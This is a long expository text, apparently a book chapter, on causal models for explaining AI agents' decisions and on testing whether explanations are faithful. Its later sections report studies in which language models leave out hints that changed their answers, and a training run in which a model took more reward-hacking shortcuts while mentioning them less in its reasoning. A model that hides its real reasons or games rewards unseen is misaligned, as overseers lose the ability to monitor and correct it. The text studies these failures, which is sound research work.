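A counterfactual search works on a system with no readable rules, but it shows only that a different input would have led to a different decision. It doesn't show how the inputs combine or what the agent's action was likely to achieve. An agent that learned its behaviour may have no rule or goal that a trace could include. An agent that faces chance chooses an action for its likely results, which may differ from the actual results. A causal model provides the missing structure as a set of variables and equations that describe how each variable depends on the others.

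### Variables, equations and interventions

Suppose a self-driving car is approaching a crossing. Let *R* be 1 if the light is red, *P* be 1 if a pedestrian is crossing, and *B* be 1 if the car brakes. The car brakes for either reason, so

$$B = R \vee P$$

where ∨ means "or". The signal's timing and the pedestrian's plans determine *R* and *P*, and the model doesn't explain them.

Miller uses Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's formal definition of a structural causal model. The model contains exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous variables, each with an equation that determines its value. Every variable has a range of possible values. If the equations contain no loops, fixing the exogenous variables determines all the others.

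An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. This is different from observing the value. Someone who sees that the car did not brake can infer that the light was green, but disabling the brakes sets *B* to 0 without changing the light. To answer "What if the pedestrian had not been there?", we intervene to set *P* to 0, leave *R* as it was, and work out *B*.

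A causal model of a decision can have different arrows than a causal model of the world. In nature, an animal's genes determine both its species and its number of legs, so an arrow from legs to species would be wrong. In Miller's program for sorting pictures of arthropods, the number of legs helps to cause the species label, so a model that explains the program's answer should include that arrow.

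### A car with two reasons to brake

Now suppose the light is red, a pedestrian is crossing, and the car brakes. The simplest test of whether something caused the braking is whether the car would have braked without it. The car would still have braked for the pedestrian if the light had been green, and for the light if there had been no pedestrian. The test therefore identifies neither as a cause, although either alone was enough to make the car brake.

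Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause solves this problem, but it has several versions. Miller uses the one Halpern published in 2015. Under this version, the values *X = x* are an actual cause of an event if they meet three conditions:

1. *X = x* and the event are both true in the actual situation.
2. Changing *X* to some other values would prevent the event, while some set of other variables (possibly empty) stays at its actual values.
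3. No smaller part of *X = x* meets the first two conditions.

Neither the red light nor the pedestrian is an actual cause alone, because the car would still brake if only one of them were absent. It would not brake if both were absent, so the actual cause is the pair. Miller calls each member a partial cause.

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) uses an earlier version from 2005. That version allows the other variables to take values they did not actually have, as long as the event would still have happened under those values with *X* unchanged. If we remove the pedestrian, the car still brakes for the red light, and changing the light to green then prevents the braking. The red light therefore counts as a cause by itself, as does the pedestrian.

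| Test | What caused the braking |
|---|---|
| Would it have happened otherwise? | Nothing |
| Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition | The red light, and separately the pedestrian |
| Halpern's 2015 definition | The red light and the pedestrian together |

The choice of version can change the explanation a passenger hears. Under the 2005 version, "because the light was red" is a complete cause, but the passenger may conclude that the car would have driven on if the light had been green. Under the 2015 version, the same answer is only half of the cause.

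Holding other variables at their actual values made no difference for the car, but it matters when one cause pre-empts another. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it before Billy's can hit it. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw is a cause. Removing Billy's throw never prevents the bottle from breaking, because Suzy's rock still hits it.

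This works only if the model includes a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the bottle. In a model with only the two throws, the bottle would break if either person throws, which is the same equation as the car's. The 2015 definition would then wrongly make the two throws a joint cause, even though every equation in the model would be true.

### Contrastive questions in a causal model

Miller extends the definition to two kinds of contrastive question. In one, "why P rather than Q?", Q did not happen. The answer gives each variable an actual value and an alternative value. The actual values must be part of a cause of P, and the alternative values must be part of a cause of Q in some hypothetical situation that the model allows. To incorporate Lipton's Difference Condition, Miller requires the two values of each variable to differ. The answer must also include every variable that qualifies.

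If someone asks why the arthropod program chose "bee" rather than "fly", the answer is that the animal has a stinger and four wings, whereas a fly has no stinger and only two wings. The answer omits the number of legs because bees and flies both have six.

When someone asks "why P here but Q there?", both events happened, so the explainer can compare two real situations without constructing a hypothetical one. For the delivery robot that went to the charger today but delivered a parcel yesterday, the answer is its battery level on each day.

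Sometimes the equations differ instead of the values. Suppose the battery was at 25 percent on both days, but overnight a programmer raised the charging threshold from 20 to 30. Miller's definition then gives the old and new equations as the answer. It also covers the question of why two situations had the same outcome when the person asking expected different ones.

The contrast between charging and delivering leaves out the ranking of the robot's rules. If the battery is at 15 percent and there is a parcel on board, the contrast consists of two battery levels, 15 percent and at least 20 percent. The ranking is not a value that differs between the two cases but part of the equation for the robot's action. Miller deals with this by separating causes from explanations. An explanation must include something the listener did not know, and this can be the relevant part of an equation. The waiting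 customer would then learn that a low battery sends the robot to the charger even when it is carrying a parcel.

The same principle shortens other answers. If a passenger can see the pedestrian but not the traffic light, the explanation of the braking only needs to mention the red light. If the foil is impossible, no situation in the model produces it, so there is no contrast to report.

Miller shows that these definitions have properties philosophers expect of a contrastive explanation, but acknowledges that it is hard to argue that any such definition is correct. Applying them requires a complete causal model and a record of what the listener knows, neither of which the definitions provide.

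### Following an action to its reward

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) builds a causal model for an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards, but does not learn a description of how the game works. It can take four actions, and nine variables describe its situation.

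The method requires a causal graph and a record of the agent's training. Each arrow in the graph belongs to an action. For example, the action "train marine" has arrows from the number of supply depots and the number of barracks to the number of allied units. The chains end at the variables that bring rewards, which are the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed. The method has four steps:

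1. A person draws the graph.
2. During training, the software records the situation before and after each action and uses regression to fit an equation for each action's effect on each variable.
3. To answer "why did you do A?", it follows the chain from the variable that A changes to the rewards. It reports the two ends of the chain and leaves out the middle.
4. To answer "why did you not do B?", it uses the equations to estimate the conditions under which B would have been the best choice. It then compares the two chains and reports the values that differ.

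In their example, the agent builds a supply depot and someone asks why it did not build barracks. The agent has one depot, and the best number in simulation is three. The answer given is that building a depot is "more desirable" because it leads to more depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. But barracks serve the same goal in the same way, so the goal does not explain the choice. The agent chose the depot because it had one instead of three, and the answer leaves out both numbers.

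Besides the graph, the method assumes that the agent has a limited set of separate actions and that rewards come at the end of the chains. Nashed and colleagues consider these strong assumptions. Madumal and colleagues reply that deciding which way the arrows point is much easier than writing the equations, and that one can test the choice against data. They also found that people who received these explanations predicted the agent's next action better than people who received none.

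A more basic problem is that the equations describe the game instead of the agent. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which develops the method further, acknowledges that the equations show why an action would be a good idea, not why the agent chose it. An agent that built depots because of a quirk in its training would get the same explanation as one that built them because of the shortage.

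The newer method therefore fits a small decision tree to the agent's recorded choices and takes the reasons from the tree. Its explanations also include what the action makes possible later. In 240 explanations that people wrote about StarCraft agents, references to time, such as future actions, were the third most common element. One person wrote that the agent would want barracks so it could then train soldiers. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C.

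The software produces such an answer by taking the conditions that led to the action in the tree and keeping those that also appear in the action's causal chain. A neural network trained on sequences of actions then predicts which later action this one enables. If someone asks why the agent trained marines instead of building barracks, the answer is that it has fewer allied units than the best number, 18, and training marines enables an attack. The rewards still appear as the goal.

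For a why-not question, the software moves a value just past the tree's threshold. In one example, the agent has three barracks and the threshold is two, so the software compares 3 with 1.99. Rounding 1.99 to two gives a usable answer, since barracks come in whole numbers.

Filtering the tree's conditions with the causal graph can also remove a real reason. In another example, the tree's conditions for building a depot involved the numbers of allied units and barracks. The explanation kept only the number of allied units, because barracks are not on the path from depots to rewards. If the agent does respond to the number of barracks, the explanation omits a habit that a developer might want to correct.

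### Finding causes in the agent's calculation

Some agents plan with an explicit model of chance, called a Markov decision process. It lists the possible states and actions, the probability *T(s, a, s′)* that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s′*, and the reward *R(s, a, s′)* for that step. The agent works out the value of each state from the values of the states that could follow:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

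The discount *γ* makes later rewards count for less. "Max" means that the agent takes the action with the highest total.

Nashed and colleagues use these equations as a causal model, so they don't have to draw a graph. To explain an action by facts about the current state, such as the agent's location, they change those facts and keep the agent's policy (its choice of action for every state) fixed. To explain it by rewards or probabilities, they change those and recalculate the agent's choice.

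Their main algorithm, MeanRESP, tests possible causes against the 2005 definition and scores them in three steps:

1. Take a possible cause, consisting of one or more variables, and try its other values to see whether the action changes.
2. If it does not, let other variables change too, first one at a time and then in larger groups, as the definition allows.
3. Calculate the share of trials in which the possible cause made the difference, and divide it by one plus the number of other variables involved.

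If the car faces only a red light, changing it to green prevents the braking. That is one success across the light's two possible values, so the light scores 1/2. If there is also a pedestrian, changing the light alone has no effect. The algorithm then tries both values of *P*, and the light makes a difference only when the pedestrian is absent. The light and the pedestrian each score 1/2 × 1/2 ÷ 2 = 1/8. The red light is sufficient for braking in both cases, so even a strong cause can score low when another cause is also sufficient.

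Nashed and colleagues test the method on a robot in a grid with several goals, a repair location and a limited time before it breaks down. In one case, the robot moves left with two steps remaining, and the time to failure has the highest score (0.85), followed by the robot's location (0.68). A template could turn this into "I went left because I was about to break down."

Knowing which rewards caused a move can help a developer find a design fault. In another case, the robot loses one point for each repair, and the rewards at goals 1 and 3 both help to cause its move to the left. When it gains two points for each repair instead, only the reward at goal 3 is a cause. The robot still moves left, but it now plans to collect the repair reward again and again, so it will never reach goal 1. The list of causes does not include the repair reward, so the developer would have to notice that goal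 1 was no longer listed and work out why.

Probabilities can be causes too. The robot chooses between moving left, which takes it to one cell with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, and moving right, where the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.99. Both pairs of probabilities help cause its choice. The method can explain why the robot chose a move with those probabilities, but not why it landed in the less likely cell.

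The designers have to supply the decision process, which a planning agent needs anyway. They also choose the range of values the algorithm tries. In the repair example, rewards could range from −100 to 100. Goal 4 already had a reward of 100, so the algorithm could not raise it and did not count it as a cause, though it might have with a wider range. If the agent is a neural network with no readable rewards or probabilities, the method can test only the network's inputs.

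### Simulating a scene many times

Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid a fixed graph altogether. They argue that a graph of a busy road would be hard to keep both complete and readable, could grow too large to use, and might need recalculating whenever the scene changed. Their method, CEMA, instead uses a simulator that can produce many possible continuations of a scene. It works in four steps:

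1. Roll the recorded scene back to a moment before the action in question.
2. Simulate many continuations from there. For each, record whether the car takes the action and how well it does on measures such as travel time and collisions.
3. To find the action's purpose, compare the average results with and without the action. The measure with the largest difference comes first.
4. To find which events led to the action, describe each simulation by features such as another vehicle's average acceleration. Then fit a simple classifier that predicts the action from these features, and rank them by their weights.

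In one scene, a vehicle cuts in front of the self-driving car and slows down, and the car changes lanes. When a passenger asks why, CEMA's answer is "To decrease the time to reach the goal." When the passenger asks why changing lanes was faster, CEMA's answer is that the other vehicle is slower and is decelerating. The first answer comes from comparing the results, and the second comes from the classifier.

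CEMA builds on a psychological model by Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas, in which people judge a cause by how strongly it correlates with the outcome across imagined alternatives. Suppose the light at the crossing is red in half of the simulations and a pedestrian crosses in a tenth of them, independently of the light. The correlation with braking is then about 0.90 for the red light and 0.30 for the pedestrian. In the real scene both were present and either alone was enough to cause braking, so the difference comes only from how often each occurs in the simulations. CEMA's classifier could rank the two causes differently, but it learns from the same simulations.

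How far back CEMA starts its simulations also matters. If it goes back only one second, the light may be red in every simulation, so the car always brakes and there are no simulations without braking for comparison. Going back further allows the light to vary, but the scene may also become less like the one the passenger saw.

Developers therefore have to supply the simulator, the features, the measures of success and a way to choose the rollback point. A separate program must also turn the passenger's question into a description of the action.

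### Computing cost and the risk of a wrong graph

| | Madumal and colleagues | Nashed and colleagues | Gyevnar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model describes | The effects of actions in the game | The agent's calculation | Possible continuations of a scene |
| What people supply | The causal graph | The decision process and ranges of values | The simulator and features |
| Main computing cost | Fitting equations | Testing combinations of variables | Running simulations |
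| Main risk | Wrong arrows | Missed causes in large problems | Unrealistic simulations |

The method by Madumal and colleagues runs quickly because a person has already done the hardest part. Fitting the equations took between 0.001 and about 3.3 seconds across six test tasks.

An exact search with MeanRESP takes much more computation. Ten variables can form 1,023 possible causes, and twenty can form more than a million. For each one, the algorithm may have to try many combinations of the other variables' values. Nashed and colleagues therefore also offer a version that tests a random sample. They prove that it never reports a false cause under the model's equations, but it can miss a real one. By their formula, a cause with a score of 0.1 has at most about a 12 percent chance of being missed after 20 samples and a 0.5 percent chance after 50.

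The amount of computation CEMA needs depends mainly on how many simulations it runs and how long each one takes. CEMA does not have to search through every combination of variables, but each simulation must predict how all the vehicles in the scene will move.

An extra arrow in a hand-drawn graph is harder to notice than a missing one. If the designer of the StarCraft graph forgot that depots affect the number of allied units, there would be no path from building a depot to the rewards. The software could not explain that action, so the mistake can be easy to notice. If the designer instead drew an extra arrow directly from depots to destroyed buildings, regression could still fit an equation that predicts well, because both numbers tend to rise during a winning game. The explanation would then include an effect that does not exist.

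*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says the weakness of this approach is its hand-made graph, and describes later methods that learn a graph from the agent's experience. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) presents one such method. It doesn't need an expert to draw the arrows, but someone still has to divide the environment into variables such as "depots" and "allied units", which is difficult if the agent sees only pixels.

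Nashed and colleagues avoid wrong arrows by taking the graph from the agent's equations. They prove that the graph preserves the causes of the agent's choice when the agent plans a limited number of steps ahead. Without that limit, the graph can contain loops, and the software has to cut some connections to remove them, which makes the result approximate. Some of the agent's figures, such as its probability of slipping, may be wrong, but the explanation can still correctly identify the figure that led to the choice.

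CEMA's causal assumptions are built into its simulator. If the simulated drivers never slow down to let the car merge, changing lanes will seem riskier than it is, and the explanation may give too much weight to avoiding a collision. Gyevnar and colleagues found that CEMA still identified the right causes with fewer simulations and a less accurate simulator. A developer should still check how the simulated drivers behave in the kind of scene being explained, because running more simulations will not correct a mistake that every simulation shares.

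## Checking that the explanation matches what produced the action

An explanation can follow correctly from a causal graph or a simulator and still be wrong about the agent. To check whether it matches what produced the action, someone has to compare it with what the agent does when the facts change. Reading the explanation is not enough, because a false reason may sound as sensible as the true one.

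### How closely an explanation is tied to the decision

A trace of the running program is most closely tied to what produced the action, because the software that chose the action also recorded it. A trace can still mislead if it omits a fact or if a programmer changed a rule but not its label.

A simpler model fitted afterwards, such as the decision tree for the StarCraft agents, played no part in the decision. Suppose a delivery robot has learned to go to its charger when its battery is low, which is usually the case at nine in the morning. A tree fitted to its choices might contain the rule that the robot goes to the charger whenever it is before 9:30, and this could match 97 of its last 100 choices. The rule would still give the wrong reason for them, because changing the robot's clock would make no difference to where it went.

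A language model's own account of its reasons is the explanation least closely tied to what produced the action. The same network produces both the action and the account, but Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* that common training methods never reward a model for correctly predicting its own behaviour in a separate conversation. Reasoning written before the answer is somewhat closer to the decision than an explanation written afterwards, because the model reads that reasoning while producing the answer.

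This order shows where to expect errors, but it doesn't replace a test, because a fitted tree may happen to be right and a trace may be incomplete.

### Changing the cause and running the agent again

The basic test treats an explanation as a prediction about what the agent would do in a slightly different case:

1. Restore the situation in which the agent acted and run it again without changes. If the action varies from run to run, later differences may be due to chance.
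2. Change only the cause given in the explanation. The agent should now take the alternative action that the explanation implies.
3. Put that cause back and change something the explanation left out. The action should stay the same.
4. Repeat this for many decisions and count the failures of each kind.

Suppose a program explains 100 of the learned robot's trips to the charger, each time with the answer that the robot charged rather than delivering because its battery was low. A tester recreates the trips in a simulator. When the tester raises the battery to 60 percent, the robot delivers in 80 cases and still goes to the charger in 20. The tester then restores the low battery and changes the weather, which none of the explanations mentioned, from rain to dry. The robot delivers in 15 cases.

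| | Dry weather makes no difference | Dry weather leads to delivery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller battery leads to delivery | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Fuller battery makes no difference | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

$$\text{false-cause rate} = \frac{20}{100} = 20\% \qquad \text{missed-cause rate} = \frac{15}{100} = 15\%$$

Both rates are necessary because a program can improve one by making the other worse. An explanation that listed every sensor reading would never miss a recorded cause, but most of its reasons would be false. Here, 70 explanations pass both tests.

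The missed-cause rate covers only the rain. The robot may also respond to the parcel's weight, and no list of tests can rule out every omitted cause. The false-cause rate is an estimate, and if the 100 trips are a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be between 13 and 29 percent.

### When the test itself gives the wrong answer

In 15 of the cases, neither change made a difference. The low battery and the rain may each have been enough on its own, just as the red light and the pedestrian were each enough to make the car brake. To find out, the tester changes both at once. Suppose the robot then delivers in 9 of the 15. In those 9 cases the battery was a cause, so the false-cause rate falls to 11 percent. But the rain was also a cause, and the explanations left it out, so the missed-cause rate rises to 24 percent. In the other six cases, the robot's decision must have had some other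 cause.

An unrealistic test case can also make the result unreliable. If the tester raises the battery reading to 60 percent but leaves the low-battery warning on, the robot faces a combination it never met in training, so its behavior is poor evidence about its decision on a real morning. The tester can switch off the warning as well, but the result then supports only the explanation "the battery was low", not "the reading was 15 percent", because the robot may have responded to the warning.

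Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, describe similar problems in tests of language models. An earlier method of editing cases produced medically inconsistent patients when they applied it to breast cancer records. Other changed cases are so far from the original that they test something else. For example, a model may explain that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. Asking whether the pea weighs the same as a dollar bill then mainly tests what the model believes about dollar bills.

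Changing one feature at a time can miss reasons that involve a combination of features. Mayne, Kang and colleagues therefore mostly compare pairs of cases from existing datasets that differ in at most two features. This keeps the cases realistic, but when two features differ, the tester can't tell which one changed the decision. Such pairs are better for scoring a model's explanations overall than for investigating one decision.

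### Whether language models mention what changed their answers

Hint tests estimate how often a language model's explanation leaves out a cause of its answer. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, adds a hint that points to one of the answers, and keeps the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases the hint is a known cause, so any explanation that doesn't mention it is incomplete.

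*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues, which found that models followed biased cues without mentioning them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such cues in its reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

Young put 498 questions to 12 open-weight models, with six types of hint, in 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 of them. Individual models acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 percent of these cases, so their missed-cause rates ranged from about 10 to 60 percent. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the type of hint, and models acknowledged only 53.9 percent of the hints that exploited their tendency to agree with the user.

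By a keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 percent of their reasoning but in only 28.6 percent of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. The count doesn't establish that, since a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. Whatever the cause, a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

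These percentages also depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A gap of a few points between models in different studies therefore means little.

Other studies found even sharper contrasts, so a model that reliably reports one kind of influence may still leave out another. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), models doing mathematics acknowledged more than 80 percent of correct hints given as equations but often less than 10 percent of correct hints in a simpler form, even though both kinds made their answers more accurate. Young cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones.

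*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) places the hint inside the model's reasoning instead of the question. In one example, the researchers insert a reason for leaving Einstein out of an answer. One version is mild, saying that pseudo-scientific groups have misused his name, and another is an outburst of hatred for humans. The researchers find that the inserted reasoning affects the output, but the models don't disclose its influence. Written reasoning can therefore cause an answer even when the explanation given afterwards is unfaithful.

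### Whether models' counterfactuals about themselves hold

A model can also state what would have changed its decision, and this is easy to check. In a 2025 study, Mayne and colleagues asked seven models to judge, for instance, whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, given only the person's age (80 values) and education (24 levels). They tested each model on all 1,920 combinations, so they knew exactly where its answers changed. They then asked the model for a counterfactual and tested it in a new conversation that did not include the model's earlier answer.

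When the models were free to suggest any change, 97 percent of their counterfactuals on this task worked, but the changes were often much larger than necessary. On a similar task about house prices, the model o3 answered 46 percent of the time with the largest house in the dataset, which had five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. o3 would have called such a house expensive, but this answer gives a user almost no idea of what its judgement depends on.

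When the researchers asked the models for the smallest change that would work, the success rate on the income task fell to 36 percent. The suggested changes were usually too small. Across all three tasks, the models found the smallest change 14.9 percent of the time with this instruction and 2.9 percent without it.

Random variation explains few of these failures. For one model, 91 percent of the failed counterfactuals also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Arithmetic was not the main obstacle either, since o3 always picked the nearest of four cases when asked to. In the 30 samples of reasoning that the researchers read, DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote about the classifier as if it were a different system and never considered what its own decision would be. Instructing it to do so raised its success rate only from 21 to 23 percent.

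*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with text. Ten models edited film reviews, or passages that might support a given statement, to reverse their own verdicts. The edits worked 4 to 51 percent of the time for the smallest models and 87 to 94 percent for the largest. The tasks probably account for much of the difference from the 2025 study. Changing "dull" to "engaging" would reverse almost any reader's judgement of whether a review is positive, so a model can succeed without the specific knowledge of itself that it needs to find the exact income boundary.

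Kalyvas and colleagues also had the models list the important words before making the edit. This usually brought the edits closer to the passages that people had marked as evidence, but the edits did not reverse the verdict more consistently. Agreement with human judgement makes an explanation plausible, but a tester who measured only that agreement would have mistaken plausible explanations for faithful ones.

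### Whether explanations help to predict the model

A different test gives a predictor a model's answer to one question and asks how the model will answer a related one, first without the explanation and then with it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues score the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

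If a predictor is right in 70 of 100 cases without explanations and 79 with them, its errors fall from 30 to 21, a gain of 30 percent. The 2026 study applied this measure to 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 7,000 pairs of cases about topics such as heart disease and staff turnover. Other language models served as predictors. Explanations improved the predictions for every model, with gains of 11 to 37 percent.

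This gain doesn't show that the models know their own reasons, because any sensible explanation might help. The researchers therefore replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell only slightly, from 35.9 to 31.7 percent for the GPT-5 family and by less for the other families. So the models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack, but roughly nine-tenths of the benefit came from reasoning that another model could have supplied.

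Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

People gained much less from explanations than the language models did in Hong and Roth (2026), *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Twenty-eight people predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, which could be due to chance with about 700 test questions. Their confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. Explanations helped when they contained a criterion that also applied to the new question, but did harm when they contained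 a persuasive, irrelevant detail. For example, one participant read that the model had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and took this as a sign of how it would judge police officers.

### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

Developers can make explanations less faithful by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an analysis of a small training run, separate from any production model, that penalized the model for getting a high score without doing the task properly. The penalty accidentally also covered the model's written reasoning.

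Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures showing that terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run. A developer who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. But features typical of shortcuts became 26 percent more common in the model's solutions, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop.

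A developer therefore has to test faithfulness again after each round of training. Mayne and colleagues suggested in a 2026 study that developers could train models directly to give explanations with a higher predictive gain. Unlike Google's penalty, which depends on which words the model avoids, such a reward depends on what the model does in other cases. But a model might learn to satisfy the predictors used in training, so a developer would need to check the results with predictors and cases not used in training.

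### Imperfect explanations as evidence

Models' own explanations can be useful because they contain some information, are easy to obtain and allow follow-up questions. They can also reveal a cause that the tester would not have thought of. Young cites Bowen Baker and colleagues, who argue that written reasoning can be useful for monitoring a model even if it doesn't fully match the model's internal computation.

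The case against relying on these explanations is that the gains are averages, so a user can't tell whether a particular explanation is misleading. Explanations can also be weakest where people most want them. In the 2026 study, the gain was 43 percent for predictions about diabetes but only 6 percent for moral dilemmas.

A model's mention of an influence should carry different weight as evidence than its failure to mention one. Suppose a leaked answer key changes 20 of a model's 100 answers, and the model mentions the key in 12 of those 20 cases and in none of the other 80. Every answer that mentions the key did depend on it. Of the 88 answers without a mention, 8 also depended on the key, so the lack of a mention lowers the probability that the key changed an answer from 20 percent to about 9 percent but does not rule it out.

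These figures support using a model's explanation to decide what to test, but not giving it to a refused applicant or an accident investigator as the reason for a decision. Stronger models have replaced many of those studied, and their rates may differ, so anyone relying on a newer model's explanations should run the same tests on it.

### Letting a language model word a verified trace

A hybrid system takes the reasons from a trace and uses a language model only to turn them into readable sentences. For the original delivery robot, which follows written rules, the model would receive the battery reading, the parcel on board, the two rules that applied and their ranking. It might write, "I went to the charger because my battery was low, and I didn't want to run flat on the way to you," which adds a second reason that is not in the trace.

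Several checks can catch additions of this kind:

- **Number the lines of the trace.** The model attaches a line number to every reason it writes, and a program rejects any reason without a valid one.
- **Extract the reasons again.** A second model, which sees the text but not the trace, lists every reason in it. A program compares the list with the trace. This can catch a reason that has a valid number but doesn't match the line.
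- **Add a tempting fact.** The tester includes in the input that it was raining, though no rule concerns rain, and counts how often rain appears as a reason.
- **Change the trace.** If the tester replaces the battery reading with a signal that ordered the robot to the charger, the text should change too. A model that writes about low batteries regardless will fail.

Including a reason that did not help produce the action is always an error, but omitting one that did is an error only if the questioner's foil (the alternative they are asking about) requires it. For example, when the foil is delivery, the explanation must include the ranking of the rules.

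The checker also needs testing. A developer can insert a false reason into each of 50 correct explanations and count how many the checker catches. If it catches 45, it misses 10 percent. If the wording model adds a false reason to 5 percent of its explanations, about 0.5 percent of all explanations would reach users with a false reason, assuming the model's own errors are as easy to detect as the inserted ones. When an explanation fails the check, the system can use a fixed sentence pattern instead.

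The hybrid doesn't need written rules. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares models' own rationales with verbal descriptions of separately calculated scores for how much each part of the input mattered. It judges both by whether they help a predictor anticipate the model's answers to new questions. But the scores are estimates, so an accurate description of them can still name the wrong cause.

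For an agent built on a language model, the trace may record every file it read and every command it ran, but no rule connecting them. The hybrid can accurately report that the agent opened a file and then deleted it. If the report adds "because the file was out of date", that reason comes from the agent's own reasoning and may be false even if it is copied correctly. A developer can test the reason by giving the agent a copy of the folder with a current version of the file and checking whether the agent still deletes it.

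## Measuring whether explanations improve understanding and decisions

A faithful explanation may not help its reader use the agent better. Testing whether it does requires an experiment with people, which developers often skip. *Features of Explainability*, by Greta Warren, Mark Keane and Ruth Byrne, cites a review that found only 21 percent of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations included any test with users.

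### Three abilities to test

Suppose a dispatcher at a pharmacy sends each parcel either with the delivery robot or with a human courier. A program recommends one or the other and explains why. The explanations might improve three different abilities:

| Ability | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Predicting the system | The dispatcher sees a new parcel and says what the program will recommend |
| Deciding well with the system | The dispatcher sees the recommendation and the explanation, then chooses |
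| Deciding well without the system | Someone switches the program off, and the dispatcher chooses alone |

Researchers call a test of whether people can predict a program's decisions a prediction task. A good score on it doesn't guarantee good decisions. If a dispatch program wrongly treats a courier as slow, a dispatcher who understands the program perfectly will predict its mistakes, but must then overrule them to decide well. A dispatcher who accepts every recommendation will decide as well as the program does and may learn nothing.

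A loss of skill can stay hidden as long as the system is running. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study of accountants whose lost skills became apparent only after software they had used for years was withdrawn.

### Why and why-not answers

Lim, Dey and Avrahami ran an early test of explanations in 2009. In their second experiment, 158 people learned about a system that acts on information about its surroundings, then answered questions about its behavior. "Why" explanations helped people understand the system more than "why not" explanations did. "What if" and "how to" explanations did not help people answer more questions correctly.

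This experiment probably understates the value of why-not explanations, which help people who expected a different outcome. The participants were new to the system and had little reason to expect one action rather than another, whereas a customer waiting for a parcel does expect a particular outcome. The result is therefore a weak reason for a designer to choose "why" over "why not".

What-if explanations may have done poorly simply because they give no reason for the action, so the learner still has to work out the rule from examples.

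"Why" explanations also led to stronger trust in the system. Later experiments often found that trust and understanding did not rise together.

### Counterfactual against causal explanations

Warren and colleagues tested 127 people on an app that estimates whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app uses a standard formula with five inputs: units of alcohol, weight, drinking time, gender, and whether the stomach is full. Participants first judged 40 cases and saw the app's decision after each one. One group also read a counterfactual explanation, for example that 3 units instead of 4 would have kept John under the limit. A second group read a causal explanation, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units". A control group saw only the decision. Everyone then predicted the app's decisions in 40 new cases, with no feedback or explanations.

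| Group | Correct predictions, both phases | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.83 | 26.15 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.79 | 20.21 |
| Decision only | 59.0% | 25.86 | 23.12 |

Guessing would give 50 percent, so nobody learned the app very well. The counterfactual group did significantly better than the control group, getting about two more cases right in every 40. The causal group did not differ significantly from either group.

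People given counterfactual explanations were more satisfied with them and trusted the app more than people given causal ones. Neither kind of explanation differed significantly from no explanation on either measure. The causal explanations had the lowest ratings, perhaps because they added so little. Participants could already see that John had drunk 4 units, whereas the counterfactual explanation gave them a new number and showed that the limit lay between 3 and 4 units.

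That extra number makes the comparison hard to interpret, because the two groups received different amounts of information as well as different wording. Celar and Byrne removed most of the difference in information in their first experiment, with 177 people. Their counterfactual explanations said that a person would have been over the limit "if she had drunk more units of alcohol", and the causal ones said that she was under it because she had drunk few units. People still rated the counterfactuals as more helpful, but the two groups predicted equally well.

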